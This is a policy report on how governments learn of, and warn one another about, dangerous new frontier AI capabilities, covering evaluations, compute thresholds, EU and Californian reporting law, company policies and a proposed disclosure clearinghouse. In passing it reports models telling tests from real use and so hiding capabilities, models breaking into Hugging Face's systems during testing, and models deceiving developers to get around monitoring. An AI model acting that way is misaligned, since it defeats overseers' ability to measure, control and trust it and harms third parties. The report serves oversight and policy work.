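# International notification and coordination when AI systems reach new capability levels

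## What it means to notify other countries of a new AI capability

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. Occasionally a developer trains one with a dangerous new capability, such as finding unknown flaws in widely used software without human help. Capability notification means telling an authority that this has happened, or is about to, whether or not anyone has been harmed. International notification means telling governments other than the developer's own. There is no worldwide duty to do this. Governments rely instead on company policies, a few national and state laws, and voluntary contacts between public bodies, most of which deal with harm after it has happened.

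The developer nearly always knows about a new capability first. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, notes that frontier companies hold much of the relevant technical expertise. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, warns that without some view into development, a catastrophically dangerous model could be trained and released before officials knew it existed.

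### How a developer finds out

A capability level is what a model can do in a given field. A capability threshold is a level, set in advance, at which a developer or government must act. In a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop this approach, compared such thresholds to tripwires that require protections Y to be in place if a model has capability X.

It is hard to tell whether a model has reached a given capability threshold. For advice on biological weapons, the ideal experiment would give novices the model and some basic equipment and test whether they succeed more often than novices without the model. Nobody can run that experiment safely. Testers can substitute laboratory work on a harmless organism, but this is slow and expensive, so they mostly ask the model questions that are easier than the real task. A model that does badly on these questions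 is probably far from the threshold, but good results are weaker evidence that a model has reached it, because answering questions about biology is not the same as coaching someone through building a weapon.

Developers test a model at several points in its life. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires a full assessment before the first outside release of a new frontier model. After each round of post-training (the refinement that follows a model's initial training), Google also checks saved versions of the model, called checkpoints, for a material jump in ability, and it continues to assess models after release. It sets "alert thresholds" below its critical levels to flag a model that might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. When OpenAI revised its own policy in April 2025, it justified frequent testing on the grounds that it could now improve models without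 a major new training run, so a schedule tied to big runs would miss some of the gains.

Some governments also test advanced AI models, through bodies known as AI safety institutes. Some of these now have other names, such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). AISI has evaluated frontier models since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. A UK government factsheet, *AI Security Institute* (2025), lists cyber security, assistance with biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and human influence among the subjects AISI evaluates. Developers sometimes give an institute a model before release, and the institute can then inform its own government. AISI also works with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which advises businesses.

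AISI's work on Mythos Preview, a model from the US developer Anthropic, shows how provisional a finding can be. The institute tests hacking ability on "cyber ranges", simulated company networks that a model must break through step by step. One range has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. AISI had already published results for one version of the model when it received a newer checkpoint with the same name. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer checkpoint completed the 32-step range in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10.

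Even a single version of a model can look weak or strong depending on how much computing the testers allow. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 12 frontier models on seven benchmarks. On the tests outside cybersecurity, it used budgets ten to a thousand times the usual ones, counted in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Models could also submit answers repeatedly and summarise their earlier work to keep going. Scores on several benchmarks kept rising well past the budgets at which published tests normally stop. Newer models reached higher scores at the large budgets, so a fixed budget understates ability by more as models improve. A finding that a model is "below the threshold" therefore applies only to the computing budget, tools and effort that the testers used. Different prompting or further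 training might also bring out an ability that the first tests missed.

Tests can also overstate a model's abilities, as when the model has memorised a published test. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the second *International AI Safety Report* that it is increasingly common for models to distinguish tests from real use, and warn that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release. More computing power would not obviously solve this problem.

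### Capability notification and incident notification

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) is a fairly clear example of news about a capability. Published on August 7, it announced that OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI had reached its conclusion the night before, though Astra had not attacked anyone.

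An incident notification, by contrast, is a report to an authority that an AI system has caused harm or nearly done so. For example, on July 21 OpenAI (2026) disclosed a security incident involving its models, which had a victim and could be investigated. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company’s Systems by Mistake* (2026), the models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was measuring their hacking ability with some safeguards lowered.

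Both of these were public statements, so they are better examples of what a notification would contain than of how to deliver one. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the Astra news went to a news outlet first, so a foreign ministry with no other source would have learned of it there.

Most existing schemes cover incidents. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, makes a similar distinction in its slides for a May 2026 workshop (NIST, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, 2026). The slides define incident reporting as a formal message to an authority after the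 event and within a set time. They put "capabilities of concern" under information sharing, a looser and continuing exchange with no deadline.

Incident schemes also have gaps. California's law, for example, did not cover the Hugging Face intrusion (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). But even an incident law without gaps would not have applied to Astra on August 7.

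### Five steps from detection to action

A warning is useful abroad only if someone detects the new ability, judges it against a threshold, reports it to the home government, tells other countries, and acts on the warning. Each step brings in people who did not know before, and the message can stop at any step.

When a new capability is first detected, only the developer and any institute or outside tester it has given access know about it. Detection may also come late. OpenAI did not know about the Hugging Face intrusion until a week after it happened, according to Fortune (2026). A legal deadline that runs from when the company becomes aware would have started a week after the intrusion.

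Judgement usually stays inside the company too. At OpenAI, a group of internal safety leaders reviews whether the safeguards are adequate, and the company's leadership decides. Each developer writes its own thresholds, which makes it hard for a government to compare warnings from different developers. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes common thresholds, which for misuse are based on expected harm. Its most developed proposal is a minimum threshold for cyber, though with important numerical uncertainties. For biology, it lacks key data on how much a model helps at each stage of an attack.

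*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), which considers a hypothetical government-led project, argues that the threshold for sending a notice should be well below the level at which the risk becomes unacceptable. The timeline of Astra's release supports this. OpenAI said on August 7 that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level. On September 1, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached that level, after building a new test from recently disclosed flaws and having experts work with the model against a hardened browser and operating system. It released the model two days later, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). A rule that required notice only of confirmed crossings would have given other governments two days' warning before release, instead of the 27 they had from the August 7 statement.

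The drawback of the lower threshold is false alarms, and the Frontier Model Forum warns in its slides against deadlines too short for thorough analysis. That concern seems fair for a detailed report, but it applies less to a short first message in which the developer states what it has not yet established, which is roughly what OpenAI published.

A developer may report a new capability to its home government well before the public hears about it. According to Claims Journal, OpenAI spent weeks in discussion with government officials before widely releasing its GPT-5.6 models. Whether a company must report depends on the jurisdiction. Some laws base duties on a compute threshold, a set amount of computation used in training, rather than on what the model has been shown to do.

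The home government then decides whether to tell other countries, and on what criteria. Until it does, they have no information about the capability unless the developer has told them directly. Anthropic did this when it gave Mythos Preview to the British institute, and the international network of AI safety institutes is another possible channel. Most countries have no such arrangement with a developer, so they depend on a foreign government's willingness to share. That government may see an advantage in keeping quiet about a model that can break into well-defended systems.

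The last step is to get the information to people who can use it, such as a national cyber agency, a hospital's technicians or the maintainers of a vulnerable program. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) argues that, well before a model crosses a threshold, states need to know who will act and with what authority, resources and expertise. A ministry without such a plan will spend the first weeks after a warning working out who should handle it.

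### What early notice is worth

Other countries have a stake in a new AI capability because models are used across borders. At least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, according to Bengio and colleagues, and an attacker can use a model made in another country against a target in a third. The developer can also lose control of a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that make it work, because a thief may copy them or the developer may publish them. Anyone who has the weights can train away the model's refusals, and no one can recall the copies.

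Notifying a government of a new AI capability gives it time to prepare for possible incidents. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) treats this as the main reason to tell regulators that a model is approaching a dangerous level. How much time the government has depends largely on how quickly other developers catch up. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that recent open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, performed about as well on its cyber tests as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months.

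In a hypothetical timeline, a developer finds in week 0 that its new model can discover serious software flaws unaided. It releases the model with safeguards in week 8. In week 30, another developer publishes an open-weight model that can do the same, which anyone can run with the safeguards removed. The two releases are 22 weeks apart, or about five months, which is within AISI's range.

| When the foreign government is told | Preparation before release (week 8) | Preparation before the open-weight match (week 30) |
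| --- | --- | --- |
| Week 1 | 7 weeks | 29 weeks |
| Week 8 | None | 22 weeks |
| Not at all | None | None, unless it finds out for itself |

The bottom row is the least certain. A government with good testers might work out in week 14 what the released model can do, and would then have 16 weeks, but a government without them might not find out until the first attack.

Early notice adds seven weeks of preparation in this example, however soon an open-weight model matches the capability, so it matters more when the gap is short. If the match came only 17 weeks after release, near the short end of AISI's range, a government told in week 1 would have 24 weeks to prepare, while one told at release would have 17. Early notice matters even more if the weights are stolen before release. If the theft happened in week 4, a government told in week 1 would have had three weeks to prepare, while one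 told in week 8 would already have been exposed for four.

These weeks are most useful to governments that can use the new model. AISI describes the gap as preparation time for defenders who have access to the most capable closed models, because they can use those models to find and fix their own flaws first. A government that has only the warning can patch known weaknesses and assign more staff to monitoring, but it cannot use the new model to search its own systems. It may still lack access after the model is released. OpenAI initially limited Astra's most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers, and a government outside such a group would have to ask for access as well as notice.

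## What companies must tell governments, and what they only promise

Two laws in force in December 2026 require frontier developers to report to an authority: the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Most duties under these laws begin when a model reaches a certain size, when a company releases it, or when something goes wrong. A developer that finds a dangerous new ability in an unreleased model usually has no legal deadline for telling anyone.

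### Notice of a model's size

The AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". According to the European Commission, which enforces these duties, a model can fall into this class because it is very capable or because it has a significant effect on the EU market for other reasons. Capability is hard to measure, so the Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. As Kodama and Chen (2026) explain in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for staff at AI companies, any company with such a model on the EU market must follow the Act's safety rules unless the Commission's AI Office grants a waiver.

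A developer can estimate the figure with a rule of thumb. Training a language model takes about six operations for each parameter (the adjustable numbers that make up the model) and each token of training text. Two of the six go into predicting the next token, and the other four into working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards. For a model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens, the sum is:

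6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP

This model is 20% over the EU's training compute threshold but far below the one in California's SB 53, which covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A US federal reporting rule that has since lapsed used the same figure as SB 53.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Training computation | Over the EU threshold? | Over California's? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
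| 100 billion | 10 trillion | 6 × 10^24 FLOP | No | No |
| 200 billion | 10 trillion | 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP | Yes | No |
| 200 billion | 90 trillion | 1.08 × 10^26 FLOP | Yes | Yes |
| 2 trillion | 10 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP | Yes | Yes |

*Article 52* (European Commission) gives the developer two weeks to notify the Commission, starting when the model meets the requirement or when "it becomes known that it will be met". A company that has planned its training run can do the calculation above before the run begins, so its notice may be due months before it has a finished model to test. An amending regulation that the Council of the EU (2026) approved on June 29 did not change this article.

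In the notice, the developer must show that the model meets the requirement, which it can do with its computing records. The Commission then knows that a large model is coming, but not what the model will be able to do. The developer may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size, and the Commission may reject the argument. Article 52 does not require a second notice if a model already in the class later gains a dangerous capability, such as the ability to break into power stations.

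Training computation is only a rough guide to a model's ability. Two companies can use the same amount and get different results because one has better data or methods. SB 53 counts fine-tuning and other later training towards the total, but neither threshold counts the computation a model uses when it answers. McFadyen and colleagues found that this computation can also raise a model's scores. The 100-billion-parameter model in the first row of the table would stay below both thresholds even if it were better at hacking than any person or other model.

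The best defence of a compute threshold is that it works as a first filter. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must review SB 53's definitions every year. The law, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires the department to consider whether a developer can know before training that the law applies to it, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can check the answer. A compute threshold does well on all three, while a capability threshold does badly because its results arrive only after training, depend on how hard the testers tried, and usually stay inside the company. It seems reasonable to use compute to pick out the few models that deserve a closer look, as long as someone then examines them.

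The 10^25 threshold needs updating as methods improve, and the European Commission (2025) lists it among the parts of the Act that can be changed. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, but it has to know about the model first.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes a broader scheme in which developers would report evidence of dangerous capabilities, such as deception or skill in cyberattacks, as well as harms and near misses. Neither the EU nor California has made reporting such evidence a separate duty with its own deadline.

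### When the Commission learns what a model can do

*Article 55* of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires developers of systemic-risk models to test them, reduce the risks, secure the models and report serious incidents. Most of the detail is in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which companies can voluntarily follow to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety chapter, according to Kodama and Chen. Meta has not, so it must show compliance another way and may face more requests for information.

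Each signatory writes a Framework, its general plan for managing severe risks. The Framework divides the risks into tiers, defined at least partly by what a model can do. For these risks, the company must estimate when it will have a model above the highest tier its models have reached so far. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution. The company gives the AI Office access to the Framework within five business days of confirming it. The estimate is the closest thing in current law to advance notice of a capability, but it is only a forecast, and the company might not review it for a year.

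The company puts the results for each model in a Model Report, and must give the AI Office access to it by the time the model goes on the EU market. The report also describes how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months and how the abilities of later versions may differ. If the model's capabilities change materially after release because of further training, new tools or a larger computing budget, the company must update the report. It must update the reports for its most capable models at least every six months, with a few exceptions. A company acting in good faith may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim version without delay.

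Model Reports therefore cover capabilities, but the first one may not arrive until release day. Under the Code, OpenAI's report on Astra was due by the model's European release, at least 27 days after the company first warned about the model's hacking ability. The discovery might also have required OpenAI to reassess its Framework, because the Code lists materially changed capabilities as an example of grounds for reassessment. But the Code does not specify how many days a company has to do this.

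Another exception could matter more. Companies must give the AI Office their Model Reports without redactions, unless national security laws that apply to them require some. If the US government classified a finding about what a model could do to computer networks, an American company could presumably leave it out of the European report, even though other governments would most want that sort of finding.

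The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026. It can demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, although developers have until August 2027 to make models from before August 2025 comply. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported in August 2026. Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI.

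### Reports of harm, and of risks inside the company

The rules are much more exact about incidents. Article 55 requires developers to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", and the Code turns this into deadlines that depend on the type of harm. (A separate article, 73, covers incidents with high-risk AI systems, as the European Commission (2025) notes in its draft guidance.)

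| Event | Deadline for the first report | Rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | EU Code |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including the copying of model weights out of the company | 5 days | EU Code |
| Death of a person | 10 days | EU Code |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days | EU Code |
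| Critical safety incident | 15 days | SB 53 |
| Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | SB 53 |
| Safety incident | 72 hours | RAISE Act, from January 2027 |

The European deadlines run from the day the company learns that its model was involved, and they apply even if it only suspects this with reasonable likelihood. The company must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report with a root cause analysis within 60 days after that. The Code sets no separate deadline for near misses, but it lists them among the reasons to revise a Model Report.

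California's law covers fewer events. Its four types of critical safety incident include harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a risk that a single incident will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in damage. Loss of control over a model and theft of or tampering with its weights also count, but only if they kill or injure someone. If a thief copied a model's weights and hurt nobody, the company would have five days to report it under the EU Code but would not have to report it as an incident in California.

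The fourth kind occurs when a model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. No one has to be harmed, but deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count. Reporting such an event comes close to a capability notification, since the event is largely evidence of what the model is able and inclined to do.

SB 53 also requires large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. A company may use a model this way for months before anyone outside has access. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company explains in writing. They cover risks such as a model trying to get around oversight during internal use, but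 do not have to cover what a customer could do with the model after release.

Three months is also a long time in this field. If a company's reporting dates are unrelated to when it makes discoveries, a quarterly summary has about a 30% chance of falling due within a gap as short as Astra's 27 days.

New York's RAISE Act differs from California's SB 53 more in how quickly companies must report than in what they must report. Kodama and Chen note that it requires companies to report incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days and to publish more detailed safety frameworks, but they consider the two laws otherwise quite similar. A company that discovered a new capability in its laboratory, with no incident, would probably be treated the same under both laws.

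China's binding rules cover the content that AI models produce rather than the models' capabilities. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), part of an index that compares AI companies' safety practices, a 2023 regulation requires providers of generative AI to remove unlawful content, retrain or adjust their models where necessary, and report to the authorities. Another 2023 regulation requires providers of synthetic media to report harmful material to the Cyberspace Administration of China and other departments. These rules give Chinese officials a regular channel for reports from companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, but a model's ability to design a pathogen would not trigger them.

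### Whether a report can go abroad

None of these rules requires the receiving authority to warn another country outside the EU, but European law allows it. Under *Article 78* of the AI Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Commission and member states "may exchange" confidential information with regulators in other countries when this is necessary and consistent with international and trade agreements. The other country must have a confidentiality arrangement with the EU or the member state that guarantees adequate protection, so a government without one cannot receive the information this way, even if it is highly exposed to the risk.

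The same article protects trade secrets, source code, and public and national security interests. It also preserves the authorities' existing rights and duties to exchange information and spread warnings, including across borders. The Commission could therefore apparently tell a foreign government that a certain kind of attack has become easier without sharing the Model Report. Most governments would find a short warning more useful than the report.

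A contributor to Oxford Law Blogs (2025) criticises the Act for not distinguishing between publishing information and disclosing it in confidence to a regulator. Publication can expose a company to copying, whereas a regulator must keep what it receives secret. This is a good point, and it also supports sharing information with foreign regulators, though less strongly, because a foreign government may have its own hackers or its own AI companies to promote.

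In California, the Attorney General and the Office of Emergency Services "may transmit" incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but the list does not include foreign governments. Before sending a report, the officials must strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. A warning from a Californian company would therefore normally reach Kenya, for example, only if the state chose to inform the federal government and the federal government chose to inform Kenya. The 24-hour rule is slightly more open, because the company must tell an appropriate authority "with jurisdiction" and the text does not expressly limit this to American authorities, though the legislators probably did not have foreign police forces in mind.

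The summaries about internal use are even more restricted. SB 53's clause on passing reports to others does not mention them, and the Office of Emergency Services must limit access to staff with a specific need to know. Like incident reports, the summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* requires the office to produce an annual report, from January 1, 2027, on the incidents it has reviewed. The report will contain only anonymised, aggregated information, so a foreign reader may learn how many incidents there were but probably not which model was involved.

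Other governments can rely only on what is public. The Commission must publish a list of the models it classes as posing systemic risk. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a transparency report by the time they release a new frontier model. The report must summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and the results, and cyber agencies in any country can read it as soon as it is published. Companies may redact the report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit.

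### What companies promise

Companies' own safety policies could fill the gap because they are built around capability thresholds, which the laws mostly are not. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish policies on how they would evaluate and control severe risks, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve companies had published one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Nine of the twelve policies set capability thresholds. METR's list of nine elements that recur across the policies includes security for model weights and conditions for halting development, but not notifying governments.

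The Future of Life Institute looked for such promises in November 2025 and found two among the five leading American developers it reviewed. Anthropic's policy stated that the company "will notify a relevant U.S. Government entity" if a model needed stronger protections than its ASL-2 standard, a baseline set of safeguards. This commitment is firmly worded and requires notice based on a model's capabilities, even if no one has been harmed. But as quoted, it has no deadline and covers only one government.

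Google DeepMind's promise was much weaker. If a model reached one of its critical capability levels and posed an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety", the company would "aim to share relevant information with appropriate government authorities" where this would help make frontier AI safer. Google decides what is relevant, which authorities are appropriate and whether telling them would help. The largest loophole may be the word "unmitigated", because Google has not promised to tell anyone about an ability if it believes its safeguards work. A government might still want to know, in case the safeguards fail or a competitor releases a similar model without them. Google's wording does not, however, limit the recipients to the US government.

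The institute found no commitment of this kind from OpenAI, Meta or xAI. OpenAI told the institute about its plans for responding to incidents, including the ability to withdraw a model quickly worldwide. The Chinese developer Z.ai said in a survey that it has a 24-hour communication protocol for each area of risk, with contacts at the relevant government agencies.

Rival companies may hear about a new capability before most governments do. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have signed an agreement through the Frontier Model Forum to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and "capabilities of concern". The institute could not establish how the companies use the agreement in practice.

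Independent scorers have given company policies low marks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) rated the twelve published policies against 65 criteria, drawn largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted all the best practices found among its peers would have scored 54%, so most companies could improve a good deal by copying one another. The scores cover the policies as a whole, and a company may do better or worse in practice than its policy suggests.

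Stelling and colleagues' criticism of the language in company policies applies to promises to inform governments. Most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important decisions, including whether to pause development. An outsider cannot predict from this wording what the company will do, or show later that it broke its word. Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments in later versions without a clear justification. A government that relies on a particular sentence in one of these policies should check that later versions still contain it.

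Under SB 53, a large developer that fails to follow its own published framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, so a firm promise in that framework to notify a government could become an enforceable duty. A regulator would probably struggle to prove that a company had failed to "aim to share" something. The law may even encourage vague drafting, because a company takes on less legal risk by promising less. Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what counts as a violation.

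Even a firm promise to notify a government would not settle what the government and the company would do next. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that these policies concentrate on preventing harm and neglect how companies and governments would respond together if prevention failed. It attributes the neglect to economic incentives, since a company bears the cost of preparing while the benefits are spread across everyone else. Mengesha proposes a public registry in which companies, infrastructure operators and agencies would file their plans for specific scenarios in advance, including what would trigger them. Even without penalties, the registry would let a government see before a crisis whether a developer planned to notify it.

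The newest promises are in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that companies signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in November.) Reuters reported on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. Neither date is a deadline for reporting a capability to any government. The auditors could still make a difference, since they may learn of a new ability while the model is still inside the company. Whether they may warn anyone will depend on their contracts and on the January standards, which the companies and the administration will write.

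## A proposed clearinghouse for dangerous capabilities

Anyone who discovers a dangerous new ability in an AI model needs somewhere to report it, and whoever receives the report needs to know whom to warn. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposed a US government clearinghouse that would take in such reports, judge their importance and pass them to people who can act. Dual-use capabilities can be used for defence or research, but also to cause serious harm. A model that finds flaws in a power grid's software, for example, can help the grid's owner fix them or help an attacker shut the grid down.

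The government has not created this clearinghouse, and the plan covers only American companies, law and agencies. But it specifies who would make most of the decisions between the discovery of a dangerous capability and the response to it, while current laws and company policies mostly do not.

### A method from software security

Security researchers who find a flaw in a widely used program usually follow a process called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. They tell the program's maker privately, and the public hears about the flaw once the maker has a patch ready. Publishing immediately would let attackers exploit the flaw before the maker could respond, while keeping quiet would leave it for someone else to find. If a researcher doesn't know whom to tell, or the flaw affects several makers, a coordinator such as Carnegie Mellon University's CERT Coordination Center can pass the message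 on. O'Brien and colleagues cite a guide that describes the process as repeatedly asking "who else should I tell?" until the answer is "no one".

They adapted this process to AI after interviewing 66 experts from governments, AI companies, think tanks, testing organisations and universities. Many independently complained that definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague. Companies might therefore overwhelm the clearinghouse with trivial reports if they feared being penalised for not reporting, or report too little if they doubted that the law would protect them.

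### How the clearinghouse would work

The plan has three roles. Finders are the developer's own staff, hired testers, independent researchers or government evaluators who first identify a capability. Defenders are those who can reduce the harm, such as government agencies, AI companies, cloud providers and firms that make DNA to order. The clearinghouse is the coordinator that connects them.

Reporting could be mandatory or voluntary. If it were mandatory, Congress would require developers of the most powerful models to report their test results. *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* (Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee, 2024), a short version of the plan for Congress, suggested applying this requirement to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Officials could change that threshold as methods changed. O'Brien and colleagues also wanted deadlines. They did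 not choose one for AI, but they pointed to rules for cyber incidents that give companies running critical infrastructure 72 hours to report and federal agencies one hour.

The voluntary route would be for everyone else, including employees who think their company is hiding something. They would use an online form, and those who report regularly could sign agreements in advance that set out how agencies would use and protect the information.

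Finders have several reasons to stay silent. Companies worry that trade secrets will leak and that regulators will use reports against them, and many employees and hired testers have signed non-disclosure agreements. Even checking a finding may be illegal, because a tester might have to make a controlled drug to prove that a model can design it.

O'Brien and colleagues therefore proposed legal protection for companies and whistleblowers, and limits on what a report contains. A report would identify the developer and the model, give the full results of its dangerous-capability tests, describe the safeguards, and state which chips the developer used and how much computation. It would leave out the model's design, training data and training methods, which a thief could use to build a competing system.

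The coordinator would then sort the reports. O'Brien and colleagues suggest copying a system that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) uses for software flaws. It assigns each flaw one of four responses, from "Track" at the bottom to "Act" at the top, instead of scoring its severity out of ten. The choice depends on factors such as how easily an attacker could exploit the flaw and how much the public would suffer. Sorting by response suits an office whose main job is to decide who should do what, but the ratings still need agreed meanings. As O'Brien and colleagues point out, one official might take a "high" danger to mean ten expected deaths and another might take it to mean a thousand.

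Each report would go to a working group for its type of risk, led by an agency that already knows the field. CISA would lead on cyberattacks, the Department of Health and Human Services on biological weapons, and the National Nuclear Security Administration on nuclear ones. No existing agency was an obvious choice for models that act on their own against their developers' wishes, so the coordinator would lead on those. Threats that could kill hundreds of people or more would go to the President and the National Security Council.

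O'Brien and colleagues estimated that the office would need 15 staff and $8 million a year to handle between 100 and 1,000 reports. With 1,000 reports, each would get less than four working days of one person's time, even if all 15 staff did nothing else. That is enough to send a report to the right agency, but probably not to check it.

The public would hear last, because secrecy gives defenders time. O'Brien and colleagues argue that defenders can prepare only while attackers do not know that a capability exists, or know but cannot get access to a model that has it. A public announcement would tell attackers that the capability exists and give them a reason to steal the model. But many people who run vulnerable systems would be told only when the public is, which may be late. Researchers who find software flaws often limit this kind of delay by publishing after a fixed period, commonly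 90 days, whether or not a patch exists. The clearinghouse plan has no such limit, so an agency that found a capability useful for its own spying could keep it secret for a long time.

### One report from discovery to publication

Suppose a developer tests a partly trained model on industrial controllers, the small computers that open valves and run pumps in factories and water plants. The model designs attacks that switch off the safety limits on real controllers from four manufacturers. The table shows how the developer's report would move through the plan's steps, with invented dates.

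| Day | Who decides | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Developer | The result is serious enough to report, because the attacks work on real equipment |
| 1 | Developer | The report will include the test results and safeguards but not the training methods, and fewer staff will have access to the model |
| 2 | Coordinator | This is a cyber capability with the priority "Act", so it goes to CISA |
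| 6 | CISA | The finding is real, because CISA's testers have repeated it, and the National Security Council must know, because tampering with drinking water could kill hundreds |
| 9 | National Security Council | The developer should guard the model's weights more closely, and the agencies for water and energy may know, but not yet the public |
| 10 | Developer | The model's release will wait while the controllers' manufacturers prepare patches |
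| 14 | CISA's working group | The model will search for more flaws, starting with the controllers that the largest water plants use |
| 90 | Developer and agencies | Most patches are ready, so the agencies publish a warning and the developer releases the model with safeguards |

The decision on day 0 matters most because nothing else happens without it. A duty to submit all test results would let the coordinator notice a finding that the developer had played down, but it would not help if the developer had never tested the model on controllers.

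The table has no step for telling other countries, although water plants around the world may use the same controllers. O'Brien and colleagues list warning other affected governments as a possible response. They mention the Five Eyes (the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), individual countries, and the Australia Group, in which governments coordinate export controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons. But they do not make anyone responsible for sending the warning. In this example, the National Security Council could send one on day 9. If it did not, a water company in Chile would find out on day 90, at the same time as attackers.

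In O'Brien and colleagues' cyber scenario, a hostile state builds a similar model a year later, but its attacks achieve little because American agencies have already fixed the important flaws. AISI found that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months in cyber ability, which suggests that defenders would now have less than a year. Some may also be unable to patch quickly, since a water plant, for example, may have to stop its pumps to install a patch.

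### Where the comparison with software flaws fails

The comparison holds for much of the process. In both cases, the finder often cannot fix the problem alone and may not know whom to tell, and early publicity helps attackers. The remedy may even include ordinary vulnerability disclosure, as in the example, where the model finds flaws that manufacturers then patch.

A patch removes a software flaw, but a dangerous ability stays in the model's weights. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers has something close to a patch, because it can block certain requests, restrict who uses the model or withdraw it. Once the developer publishes the weights, it cannot recall the copies, so it loses these options. Attackers then have access, and defenders' only remaining protection is that attackers may not have noticed what the model can do. That is unlikely to last, because many people test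 every major release. A clearinghouse therefore needs reports on open-weight models before publication, when the developer can still withhold the weights.

Some of those developers have no reason to report to Washington. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer said that the White House's voluntary framework for frontier models "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", two advanced open models from China. American testers could examine such a model after its release, but they would get access no earlier than anyone else.

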